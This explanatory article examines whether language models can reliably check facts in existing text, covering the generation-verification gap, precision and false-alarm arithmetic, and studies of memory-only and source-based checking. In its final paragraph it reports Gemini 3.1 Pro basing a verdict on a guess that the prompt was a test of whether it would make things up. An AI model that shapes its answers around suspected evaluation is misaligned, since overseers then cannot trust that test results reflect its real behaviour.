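# Can language models reliably check facts in existing text?

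## What does it mean for a language model to check a text?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. People use language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to write answers, summaries and articles, and to check existing text, like an encyclopedia entry, a contract or a colleague's draft. When checking a text, the model has to report which of its statements are false.

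Take a passage of three sentences:

> Tokyo hosted the Summer Olympics in July and August 2020. More than 200 teams took part. The city had hosted the Summer Games once before, in 1964.

The first date is wrong because the pandemic delayed the Games until 2021. The mistake is easy to make because the organisers kept the name "Tokyo 2020". *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) uses the same mistake to distinguish factual revision from proofreading for grammar. A model can encounter this passage in two ways.

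| | Writing it (generation) | Checking it (verification) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A request for three sentences on Tokyo's latest Summer Olympics | The three sentences, and the question of what is wrong with them |
| What it has to supply | Every name, number and date | The false statement and, ideally, the right year |
| How it can fail | It writes 2020 | It accepts 2020, or objects to 1964 |

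Checking looks like the lighter job, if only because the year is already on the page.

Models get dates wrong because of how they learn. In the first stage of training, a model practises predicting the next word across huge amounts of text, and, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), no label in that text marks a statement as true or false. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model will still produce a plausible date when the real one hardly appeared in its training text. A false date can fit a sentence as well as the true one. When the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their co-author Adam Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The usual tests make the problem worse because they give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

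### What the model has to go on

In a memory-only check, the model can use only the text and what it learned in training. Its knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff of February 2020 would have had good reason to accept the passage about Tokyo, because that was still the plan then.

A claim is a single statement that is true or false and can be checked by itself. In a source-based check, the model receives a claim and a document and judges only whether the document supports the claim, so a mistake in the document can make the verdict wrong. In a search-assisted check, the model finds its own evidence, usually on the web, and has to decide which pages to believe.

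*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tests versions of all three on the same claims. The claims came from chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and six models had to judge whether each was supported, refuted or impossible to settle. On the paper's scale, random guessing scores 0.31 and a perfect checker scores 1. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 0.60 from memory, 0.75 when given the deciding passage, and 0.71 when it had to find that passage among excerpts from up to ten web pages. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-Swallow, scored 0.44, 0.69 and 0.46 on the same tests. The two models were only 0.06 apart when given the right passage, but 0.25 apart when they had to find it. Even the ten-page test is easier than a real search, because the researchers made sure that the deciding passage was among the excerpts.

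Poor evidence can make a model less accurate than no evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 claims under an identical prompt. It was right on 81.0% when given only the claim, 87.3% when given the correct evidence, and only 38.1% when given evidence from a simple word-matching search. On 55 claims about climate, the same search lowered its accuracy by nine points instead of 43. The samples are small, and the first set comes from published fact-checks, some of which may have been in the model's training data, so 81% probably overstates how well it can judge claims from memory.

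A model can find some errors without outside knowledge, because two statements in the text cannot both be true. The Tokyo passage contains no such contradiction, but if it also said that the pandemic delayed the Games until 2021, a model could spot the problem without knowing anything about the Olympics. It could not tell from the contradiction alone which year to keep. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for such contradictions across the whole English Wikipedia. In one of their examples, one passage dates a nobleman's French title to 1515, while a table elsewhere in the encyclopedia dates it 23 years earlier. A search for contradictions cannot stop at the first page that agrees with a claim, as an ordinary fact-check may, and it can never fully prove that none exist.

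Many claims also need a date before anyone can call them wrong. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, as company policies and regulations do, so they gave each verdict as of a stated date.

### One claim, or a whole document

A language model that is given forty pages and asked "What is wrong here?" has to break the text into claims, notice the ones that the text only implies, and judge each one. A question like "Did Tokyo host the Summer Olympics in 2020?" leaves only the last step, because the person asking has already picked out the suspect claim.

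*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference in peer review. It looked for reviewers' comments that misstate what a scientific paper says. Such comments seldom state their claims outright. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" implies that the paper tests only one. The study used Jev, a cheap model that returns the probability that a statement holds in a document. Jev did no better than chance on whole comments about language-processing papers, but it was as accurate as OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-5.5 on single premises that human annotators had written out from review comments. When GPT-5.5 first rewrote each comment as a few explicit statements, without reading the paper, and Jev then checked them, the two together did about as well as GPT-5.5 alone. Even that accuracy was modest. Given one faulty comment and one sound one, GPT-5.5 rated the faulty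 one as less likely to be correct about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Surrounding text can also change a model's verdict. In the experiment by Niwa and colleagues, one small model, LLM-jp-4, accepted 54% of claims when given each claim with the passage needed to judge it. When also given the question and the full answer that the claim came from, it accepted 93%, even though its instructions were to judge only the claim. The acceptance rates of the two commercial models changed far less. An error's position in the text can matter too. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on financial documents and found that they most often missed errors in the middle.

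"Finding an error" can mean detecting it, locating it or correcting it. In the Tokyo passage, a model detects the error by judging that something is wrong, locates it by pointing at "2020", and corrects it by writing "2021". *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, includes MEDEC, which scores the three steps separately on clinical notes. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with planted errors, which are mistakes that someone inserts into a correct text so that the right answer is known. On its English notes, GPT-4o, by now an old model, gave the right yes-or-no verdict 59.6% of the time but a correct location only 34.6% of the time. Another model, Doubao-1.5, showed almost no drop, scoring 77.9% and 77.4%.

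Locating errors can be especially hard in longer material. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested models on the work logs of AI agents. GPT-5.5 scored 69.9 out of 100 at telling faulty software logs from sound ones, while two other large models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, named the exact point of failure in 17.9% and 19.1% of cases. Correcting an error seems easier than finding it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites earlier work by Tyen and colleagues in which models could repair an error when told where it was, but could not reliably find it themselves.

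### Counting hits and false alarms

A flag is a passage that the model reports as an error, and a false alarm is a flag on a passage that is in fact correct. Four measures follow:

- **Precision** is the share of flags that are real errors.
- **Recall** is the share of the real errors in a text that the model flags.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of correct claims that the model wrongly flags.
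- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low.

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, while the false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that get flagged. When errors are rare, a checker can have a low false-alarm rate and still have low precision, because even a small fraction of the many correct claims can outnumber the errors it catches.

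Suppose a document makes 200 claims and 5 of them are wrong. A checker with 80% recall flags 4 of the 5. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 10 of the 195 correct claims. About 14 claims are flagged and 4 of them are wrong, so precision is 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% leaves about 2 false alarms and raises precision to 67%. Catching all 5 errors with the false-alarm rate still at 5% would raise precision to only 34%.

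| Wrong claims among 200 | False-alarm rate | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4 | about 10 | 29% | 43% |
| 5 | 1% | 4 | about 2 | 67% | 73% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 5 | 94% | 86% |

The last row describes the same checker as the first, applied to a text in which half the claims are false. Precision = *wr* ÷ (*wr* + (1 − *w*)*a*), where *w* is the share of claims that are wrong, *r* is the recall and *a* is the false-alarm rate. Many test sets are about half errors, because their builders want enough errors to count. A model's precision on such a set is a poor predictor of its precision on a carefully written text.

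An error rate of five in 200 is realistic. Song and colleagues found factual errors in 2.5% of review comments in the natural sciences and 4.8% in language processing. Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from Wikipedia, and their system flagged 44 as contradicting something else in the encyclopedia. People confirmed 23 of these, so at least 3.3% of the facts were contradicted and 52% of the flags were correct.

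Precision can fall very low when language models check scientific papers for fabricated references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve language models, without search, on genuine and faulty references. The share of genuine references wrongly flagged ranged from 5% to 70% across the models. If 2% of references were faulty, a rate the researchers consider realistic for a conference, the best of these models would reach a precision of about 16%. That model flagged few references and caught fewer than half of the faulty ones. The model that flagged the most caught 91% of them, but at the 2% rate fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be correct.

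F1 does not solve this problem, because it ignores the correct claims that a checker rightly leaves alone. On a test that is half errors, a program that flags everything has perfect recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 67%, even though it does nothing to separate correct claims from wrong ones. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, show that this happens in practice. They gave 15 openly available models pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence, wrong in one note and right in the other, and counted how often a model flagged the first and cleared the second. Flipping a coin for each note would succeed on 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse. On one of the four test sets, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest scores on pairs, between 4.5% and 5.9%. The models were mostly small, and GPT-5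 mini, which the researchers ran on that set for comparison, scored 42.3%, so the result is stronger evidence of F1's weakness than of how the best current systems perform.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

Calling a checker reliable can mean that its flags can be trusted, which is a matter of precision. Precision matters most when a flag has consequences by itself. For example, Kim and colleagues point out that flagging a reference amounts to accusing a named author. "Reliable" can also mean that a text without flags can be trusted, which depends on the checker's recall and on how many errors the text contained.

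The second meaning is easy to overrate because most of the claims in the 200-claim example are true before any checking. The checker passes about 186 claims and only one is false, so more than 99% of what it passes is true. But a checker that flagged nothing would pass all 200, and 97.5% of them would be true. The checker is much less likely to catch every error in the document. If it has an independent 80% chance of catching each of the 5 errors, it catches all of them about one time in three.

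In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested a system in which one model answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory and another, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against passages from the official guidelines. They then reviewed all 606 of the checker's flags by hand. Between 44.7% and 50.6% of the flags marked genuine errors, depending on how the system retrieved its passages. Most of the rest were the checker's mistakes, and a smaller group came from claims that matched another source or another edition of the guideline.

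A physician who did not know the system's verdicts also reviewed 100 claims it had accepted. From this review, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (plausible range 0.7% to 6.7%). But a single run caught only 35.6% to 41.2% of the genuine errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Accepted claims were mostly true because most of the claims were true before checking. At an error rate of 3.2%, 200 accepted claims would still include about six false ones.

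## Why might checking a text be easier than writing one?

People who distrust a model's answers but use it to check someone else's text are assuming that it judges answers better than it produces them. This difference is called the generation-verification gap, and psychology, statistics and computer science all offer reasons to expect it. Those reasons hold best for a single claim that is either true or absurd, but errors in real texts are usually closer to the truth and surrounded by many correct claims.

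### Recognition and recall

Most people find it easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it unaided. On a common account of human memory, people recall a word by searching for candidates and then recognising the right one, while recognising a word skips the search. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) applies the same distinction to language models. To write the Tokyo passage, a model has to recall the year, while checking the passage seems to require only recognising it.

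Recognition is not always easier than recall, even for people. The psychologist Endel Tulving found that, with the right cues, people could recall words they had failed to recognise. Reading prose also differs from choosing from a list, because nothing marks which word might be wrong.

Psychologists study whether readers notice errors with questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although many know the Ark was Noah's. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong term of this kind. The instructions warned that some questions had no answer, and "can't say" was always one of the options. The students chose it for 39% of the faulty questions and, wrongly, for 11% of the sound ones. They answered 49% of the faulty questions as if they were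 sound.

When the researchers asked a separate group of students for the right terms (for example, which biblical figure took the animals), about 70% of the answers were correct. So students produced the right name more often than their peers noticed a wrong one. The comparison is rough, since some students may have confused "can't say" with "don't know". But the illusion shrank only a little in later experiments, in which participants could win or lose money on their answers.

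Speckmann and Unkelbach also describe earlier experiments by Erickson and Mattson that show what helps people notice errors. People fell for 52.3% of the faulty questions, but only 26.5% when the wrong name opened a statement that they had to judge true or false. When the name was Nixon instead of Moses, the illusion disappeared. A question about a single claim likewise makes the suspect detail easy to notice, while a request to check a whole document does not. A careful author's mistakes are also more like the plausible error of Moses than the obvious error of Nixon.

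### A short verdict against a long answer

A model can give a verdict in a single word, but it writes an answer as a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments), one at a time. Davidson and colleagues point out that the difficulty compounds with each token. If every token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer would be free of mistakes only 37% of the time.

The build-up of errors from writing token by token matters less for facts than the arithmetic suggests, because most tokens in an answer are not factual choices. A factual answer such as "Paris" is about as short as a verdict such as "yes". OpenAI's researchers also reject the idea that models state falsehoods because they write word by word, since human speakers produce one word at a time too. Checking a long document also takes a sequence of judgments. A checker with a 1% chance of misjudging each claim would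 get all 200 claims in a document right only 13% of the time. Many models also write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, so even a one-word verdict may come at the end of a long text.

A yes-or-no verdict is also easier to get right by luck. A random guess is right half the time for a verdict but only once in 365 tries for a person's birthday, so a model can score higher at checking than at writing without knowing any more. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a checker that always gives the more likely verdict. If 10% of claims are wrong, a checker that accepts every claim is 90% accurate, so only accuracy above 90% counts.

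### Finding a solution and checking it

Some mathematical problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses the example of two 1000-digit prime numbers. Multiplying them and checking proposed factors are both easy, but recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible. The P-versus-NP question in computer science is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

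Factoring is easy to check because the checker needs only the numbers on the page, whereas checking a sentence about the Olympics requires outside evidence. A citation helps by pointing the checker to that evidence, but someone still has to read the source and decide whether it is right.

Checking can also be harder than writing when the writer knows something the checker doesn't. Someone who multiplies two primes knows that the product has exactly two prime factors, but someone who sees only the product would generally have to factor it to be sure. Likewise, a reporter with interview notes may write a sentence in a minute, but a reader without the notes may be unable to check it at all.

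The difficulty of checking also depends on the verdict. A checker who finds one error has shown that the text is not fully accurate, and can point to the sentence and the evidence against it. A second reader then has to check only that sentence. Certifying that the text has no errors requires checking every claim in it, including the implied ones. The ease of checking a proposed solution therefore applies much more to a well-supported flag than to a verdict of "no errors found".

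### An inequality between writing and judging

In OpenAI's paper on why models hallucinate, Adam Kalai and three co-authors prove a mathematical link between writing valid statements and recognizing them. Intuitively, a model that writes only valid statements must in effect have rejected all the invalid ones, so a model that is bad at telling the two apart will write some invalid ones.

Suppose there are *v* valid statements and *e* false ones, all of them plausible, and the training text contains only valid ones. The researchers test a classifier on a half-and-half mix:

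- One half consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text.
- The other half consists of false statements, each as likely as any other.

The classifier is the language model itself. It accepts a statement if the model would write it with a probability above 1/*e*, and otherwise rejects it. Let *G* be the share of the model's own output that is false, and *C* the share of the mix that the classifier gets wrong. Then

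*G* ≥ 2*C* − *v*/*e* − δ

where δ measures how far the model's output and the training text differ in the share that lies above the cut-off. The proof treats the two kinds of wrong verdict separately.

1. Some false statements lie above the cut-off, so the classifier wrongly accepts them. Each makes up 1/(2*e*) of the mix, but the model writes each with a probability above 1/*e*, which is more than twice as large. Together they add at least twice as much to *G* as to *C*.
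2. Some valid statements lie at or below the cut-off, so the classifier wrongly rejects them. Because valid statements fill only half of the mix, doubling their contribution to *C* gives the share of the training text that lies at or below the cut-off.
3. The share of the model's output in that region is the same, give or take δ. Valid statements can account for at most *v*/*e* of the output there, since there are only *v* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*e*. The rest of the output there is false and adds to *G*.
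4. Adding the two kinds of wrong verdict gives the inequality.

Both corrections are often small. A person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so *v*/*e* is 1/364. The first stage of training tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave the statements above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions.

To see what the inequality means for a checker, suppose a model has to write people's birthdays, and then use the rule above to judge a mix of true and false ones.

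| What the model knows about each birthday | False dates among those it writes | Wrong verdicts if the false dates are random | Wrong verdicts if each false date is the one it finds likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | 50% | 50% |
| Two equally likely dates, one of them right | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
| The right date | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top row explains the factor of two. A model with no information about the dates writes a false one almost every time, but it misjudges only half of the mix. The factor converts between those two scales, and does not mean that a checker makes half as many mistakes as a writer. The factor is smaller when there are fewer possible wrong answers. For multiple-choice questions with *k* options and one right answer, the researchers prove a version of the result with a factor of 2(1 − 1/*k*), which is 1.5 for four options and 1 for two.

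The middle row shows a real generation-verification gap. A model that has narrowed a birthday to two dates can't reliably write the correct one, but it can reject nearly every random false date. The gap disappears if the false date is always the model's other candidate, because the model accepts both. People's mistakes are rarely random. The Tokyo 2020 Olympics took place in 2021, but the name could lead an author to write 2020 and a model to accept it.

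The checker in the proof also differs from the chatbots people use. It classifies text using the probabilities of a base model, which has finished only the first stage of training. Chatbots are trained further, which can make their probabilities less accurate. When someone asks a chatbot to find errors, it answers by generating more text, and the inequality does not bound the accuracy of that answer.

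### When checking takes longer

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei lists tasks that are much quicker to verify than to solve. Checking a completed sudoku takes almost no time, even if solving it took a long time. A team of engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, but any visitor can soon tell whether it works. Wei also gives a factual example, BrowseComp, a test whose questions can require searching hundreds of websites. Once someone proposes an answer, a direct search can often show whether it fits.

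Other tasks take about as long to verify as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. A few take longer to verify. Wei writes that checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it. A new diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose but years to test. Checking a BrowseComp answer and checking an essay both involve looking up facts, but the BrowseComp checker has one answer to test against stated conditions, while the essay checker has to find the claims and work out what would settle each one.

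Preparation can make checking easier. Wei gives the example of a competition mathematics problem, which anyone can mark with the answer key. For a claim in prose, the closest thing to an answer key is a passage from a trustworthy source that shows whether the claim is true. A list of famous Dutch soccer players would help only partly in marking answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", because it might omit some correct answers.

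For the essay, Wei cites Brandolini's law, an adage that the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini coined in 2013. It holds that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The number isn't meant literally, but checking something can take much longer than making it. During the pandemic, Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that took 15 minutes to make.

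The law is about human effort, so it is a weaker objection to checking by a language model, which can read forty pages in seconds. But much of Yates's work was finding experts, interviewing them and transcribing what they said, and reading faster does not supply evidence that nobody has gathered yet. The law also concerns people who care little about the truth, whereas a careful author may already have done part of the checker's work by naming sources.

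### Errors that resemble the truth

Even a checker that has everything it needs on the page can miss a subtle flaw. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It stood for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake. Kempe removed one region from the map, coloured the rest, then swapped colours among the remaining regions to free a colour for the missing one. This works if the missing region has up to four neighbours, but Kempe's argument for five neighbours was wrong. The rest of the proof was sound enough for Heawood to adapt it to prove that five colours always work.

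*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tests whether language models can judge the kind of text that they write well. Its hypothesis is that a model can learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to do the same. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do tasks including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions in two ways, by writing an answer and by choosing among ready-made ones. Online workers did only the choosing version, and they also judged whether the models' written answers and the datasets' human-written answers were correct. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one model beat the human-written answers but did worse than the workers at choosing.

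GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary of a news article depended heavily on the other options. It was right every time when they were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases. GPT-4 also gave wrong answers to simple questions about stories it had just written.

These scores are for models from 2023, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The hypothesis compares models with people, so it does not imply that a model is worse at choosing than at writing. In the same study, image systems were more accurate at choosing a picture than at making one. Still, the results undermine the inference that a model that writes well must be a good checker. They also show how much a test can overstate a checker's accuracy when the test's wrong answers are easy to spot.

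### What stands behind a verdict

The four colour theorem also has a proof that a computer has checked step by step. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976 that used a computer to work through more than a thousand cases and included hundreds of pages that people had to check by hand. Ulrich Schmidt examined about 40% of the hand-checked part for a master's thesis and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken later corrected. In 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner wrote out a proof of the theorem for Coq, a program that checks formal proofs.

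The proof assistant Coq checks every step of a proof, accepting each only if it follows by fixed rules from the definitions and earlier steps. A reader has to trust those rules, the small core program that applies them, and the wording of the theorem, but not the person or machine that wrote the proof. It can therefore be safe to let an unreliable system search for proofs, because Coq rejects bad attempts and the system can try again.

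A language model's verdict on a claim has no such guarantee. The model predicts the verdict as it predicts any other text, so the verdict is a guess, though often a good one. It can also change from one run to the next, as it did in the heart-disease experiment by Masimov and colleagues. A program like Coq cannot check most facts either, because they do not follow from a set of rules. For example, someone had to observe and record the year in which Tokyo held the Games. Ordinary software can check a sum or compare two dates within a text, but it needs evidence to tell which of two conflicting dates is right.

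When a model checks a text from memory alone, it relies on the same knowledge it uses to write. If the text gives a date, the model compares it with the date it learned in training, which is also the one it would write itself. If the training text repeats a false date often enough, the model may both write it and accept it. OpenAI's researchers note that models reproduce errors from their training text.

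If the training text never mentions a fact, the model has nothing to check it against. The same researchers prove this for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A model's verdicts cannot depend on a date it has never seen, so the true date might as well have been drawn at random after training. Suppose the model accepts a tenth of all possible dates. It will reject the true date 90% of the time and accept a false one 10% of the time, so on an equal mix of true and false dates it is wrong 50% of the time. This average is the same however many dates the model accepts.

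A memory-only check can therefore beat writing only when the model knows something about the fact but not enough to produce it, as in the example of the two birthdays. Davidson and colleagues found such partial knowledge in models they trained on invented facts. The models could verify the facts before they could state them. A supplied source or a web search can help even when the model knows nothing about a fact, because it can provide evidence that was not in the model's training text.

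## Do models recognise facts they cannot recall?

Language models can recognise some facts that they cannot produce when asked. Recognition's advantage over recall is clearest for facts a model has only partly learned, but it is too small to make a model a good proofreader of text that is mostly correct.

In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) argued early on that models that often write false statements can still be useful fact-checkers. They had four models write about topics from Wikipedia and paid workers to look up each sentence. In five-sentence paragraphs, only 10% of the sentences by Google's FLAN-T5 were factual, compared with 37% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Yet FLAN-T5 was the best fact-checker overall, ahead of both GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT.

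The comparison was uneven, because the models wrote from memory but checked each claim with the help of ten passages from Wikipedia. The researchers also ran the checks without the passages:

| Set of claims | Share that are true | FLAN-T5, with passages | FLAN-T5, from memory | ChatGPT, with passages | ChatGPT, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.7% | 93.8% | 74.4% | 92.8% | 82.0% |
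| BoolQ-FV | 70.6% | 85.5% | 56.0% | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| FM2 | 49.4% | 82.0% | 59.5% | 79.1% | 66.7% |

When the models checked claims from memory, without the passages, ChatGPT did better than FLAN-T5 on all three sets. On BoolQ-FV, accepting every claim would have been right 70.6% of the time, well above FLAN-T5's score and close to ChatGPT's. The success of FLAN-T5, the worst writer, therefore depended heavily on the passages and is little evidence of what a model can recognise unaided.

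### Teaching models invented facts

A fairer comparison has to control how often each fact appeared in a model's training text, but companies rarely disclose that text. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, 25 in each of six subjects such as medicine and politics. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They used language models to word each fact in ten ways, then trained eight openly available models on the sentences. They chose a small and a larger model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). This training included no questions about the facts.

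The researchers then measured two abilities. Generation utility is the probability that a model answers an open question correctly, such as what cures the disease. Verification utility is the share of right verdicts on yes-or-no questions:

*V* = (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*) + *wr*

As before, *w* is the share of wrong claims, *a* is the false-alarm rate and *r* is the recall. To correct for guessing, the researchers subtract the larger of *w* and 1 − *w*. They set *w* to one half for the invented facts. They also asked control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, in case the models had merely learned to accept any claim containing the new name. Accuracy on these questions hardly changed.

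All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. At one stage, a model's verdicts could be well above chance while it almost never produced the answer. More training usually closed this gap, although the small Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The usual measure of training progress, how well a model predicts the training sentences, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

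Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, especially in larger models and those trained on the facts for longer. A model may therefore still recognise a fact that it can no longer state after further training.

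In the last phase, the researchers changed the cure for the disease in every training sentence. The models gave the new cure when asked an open question, but in yes-or-no questions they accepted both the new cure and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It arises because the new sentences don't include a statement that the old fact is false. Real updates often omit this too. For example, an article can date the Tokyo Games to 2021 without adding that the earlier date is wrong.

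A model can therefore be less reliable when it checks an outdated claim than when it writes about the same subject. A model in this state would name the new cure in its own writing but approve a text that names the old one. Asking it an open question and comparing its answer with the text might catch some of these errors that a yes-or-no question misses.

The experiment shows cause and effect more clearly than any test on real facts could. However, the models were small by commercial standards, and they were given the facts in short, clean sentences after their main training.

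### Share prices, basketball and the lottery

Davidson and colleagues tested whether large commercial models behave in the same way, using OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family and Google's Gemini 3 family on records from 2002 to 2024. The records were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery, and people write about some of these more than others. The researchers made the false claims close to the truth, for example by changing basketball scores by one to ten points and altering two of the five main lottery numbers.

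Where coverage was thin, the models could neither state the records nor verify them. As coverage increased, verification improved first, and generation later caught up. The models reached this last stage earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers from any year. The stages came in the same order as for the invented facts, although nobody outside the companies can count how often these records occur in the training text.

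Guessing would produce much of the large gap that every model seems to show in the averages over all three kinds of record. A model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest with a 50% chance of being right would get 72.5% of its verdicts right, almost exactly GPT 5.4's score. The fourth column of this table gives the same calculation for each model.

| Model | Right answers to open questions | Right verdicts | Verdicts expected from knowing or guessing | Correct claims accepted | Wrong claims rejected |
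|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% | 78% | 56% |

No model beats the guessing estimate by more than about a point. On average, these models show little sign of recognising records that they cannot state, though bad guesses about some records can offset real recognition of others.

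The table also shows that a wide gap doesn't mean a model checks facts well. Davidson and colleagues found that the gap grows as models get smaller, from 28 points in GPT 5.4 to 39 in GPT 5.4 nano. But nano stated no records correctly, and its verdicts were less accurate than a coin toss.

### One disputed score, and a list of a hundred

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was better at checking scores than at recalling them, and guessing cannot easily explain the gap. It gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If half the scores it checked were correct, 84% of its verdicts would be right, compared with 75% for a model that knew half the scores and guessed the rest.

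Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 game, and that Alice is right. Asking GPT 5.4 for the score is no better than a coin flip. Asking it to judge each of the two proposed scores separately gives four possible outcomes:

| | Rejects Bob's wrong score | Accepts Bob's wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts Alice's correct score** | 70.4% | 9.6% |
| **Rejects Alice's correct score** | 17.6% | 2.4% |

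The model judges only Alice to be right in 70% of cases and only Bob in 2.4%. These figures come from multiplying the separate rates, which assumes the two verdicts are independent. They may not be, since a model that has learned a lot about a game will probably judge both scores correctly. Without that assumption, the share for Alice alone would still be far higher, as it could be anywhere from 68% to 80%, while the share for Bob alone could be anywhere from 0% to 12%.

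Suppose GPT 5.4 checks a list of 100 such scores, 5 of them wrong, as accurately as before. It would flag about 4 of the 5 wrong scores, but also 19 (20%) of the 95 correct ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be only about 19%, because errors are much rarer on the list than in the dispute.

About 80% of the model's verdicts on this list are right, but accepting every score unchecked would be right 95% of the time, so the corrected verification utility is −0.15. With these rates, the model's verdicts become more accurate than accepting every score only when nearly one score in five is wrong.

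Accuracy gives equal weight to missed errors and false alarms, which may not suit the user. Looking up only the 23 or so flagged scores would find about four of the five errors, with about a quarter of the work of looking up all 100. But changing every flagged score without looking it up would introduce far more errors than it fixed.

Even here there is a generation-verification gap: GPT 5.4 is better at checking scores than at stating them. If it had to state each score and the user flagged every mismatch with the text, the user would flag about 48 correct scores. Precision would be below 10% even if this method caught all five errors. Having the model check the scores doubles the precision, but it is still too low for a proofreader.

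### Leaning towards yes

In the basketball example, GPT 5.4 was better at rejecting wrong scores than at accepting correct ones. Across all three kinds of record, however, it accepted 82% of correct claims but rejected only 64% of wrong ones. The smaller Gemini models were also biased towards accepting claims, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was not. Guan and colleagues had already noticed that ChatGPT tended to call claims factual.

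Users can often choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning before it answers. Raising GPT 5.4's effort from low to medium left its share of right answers to open questions at 45%. It accepted more correct claims, up from 82% to 90%, but rejected slightly fewer wrong ones, down from 64% to 61%. GPT 5.4 mini changed much more, accepting 91% of correct claims instead of 71% and rejecting 43% of wrong ones instead of 54%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite moved in the opposite direction and no longer favoured accepting claims over rejecting them.

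When errors are rare, a lean towards calling claims true can raise a model's precision, the share of flagged claims that are actually wrong. On a list of 100 claims with 5 wrong, GPT 5.4 at its average rates for low effort would catch about 3 errors and raise 17 false alarms, a precision of 16%. At medium effort, it would catch about 3 errors and raise 9 or 10 false alarms, a precision of 24%. But the model also misses 39% of the errors, so its approval does not confirm that a claim is true.

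Models based some verdicts on guesses about the question itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one set of lottery numbers from 2002, reasoning that statements in such prompts often match the records, and rejected another, reasoning that the numbers were probably a test of whether it would make things up. Several models often declined to state a lottery number, but none ever declined to give a verdict.

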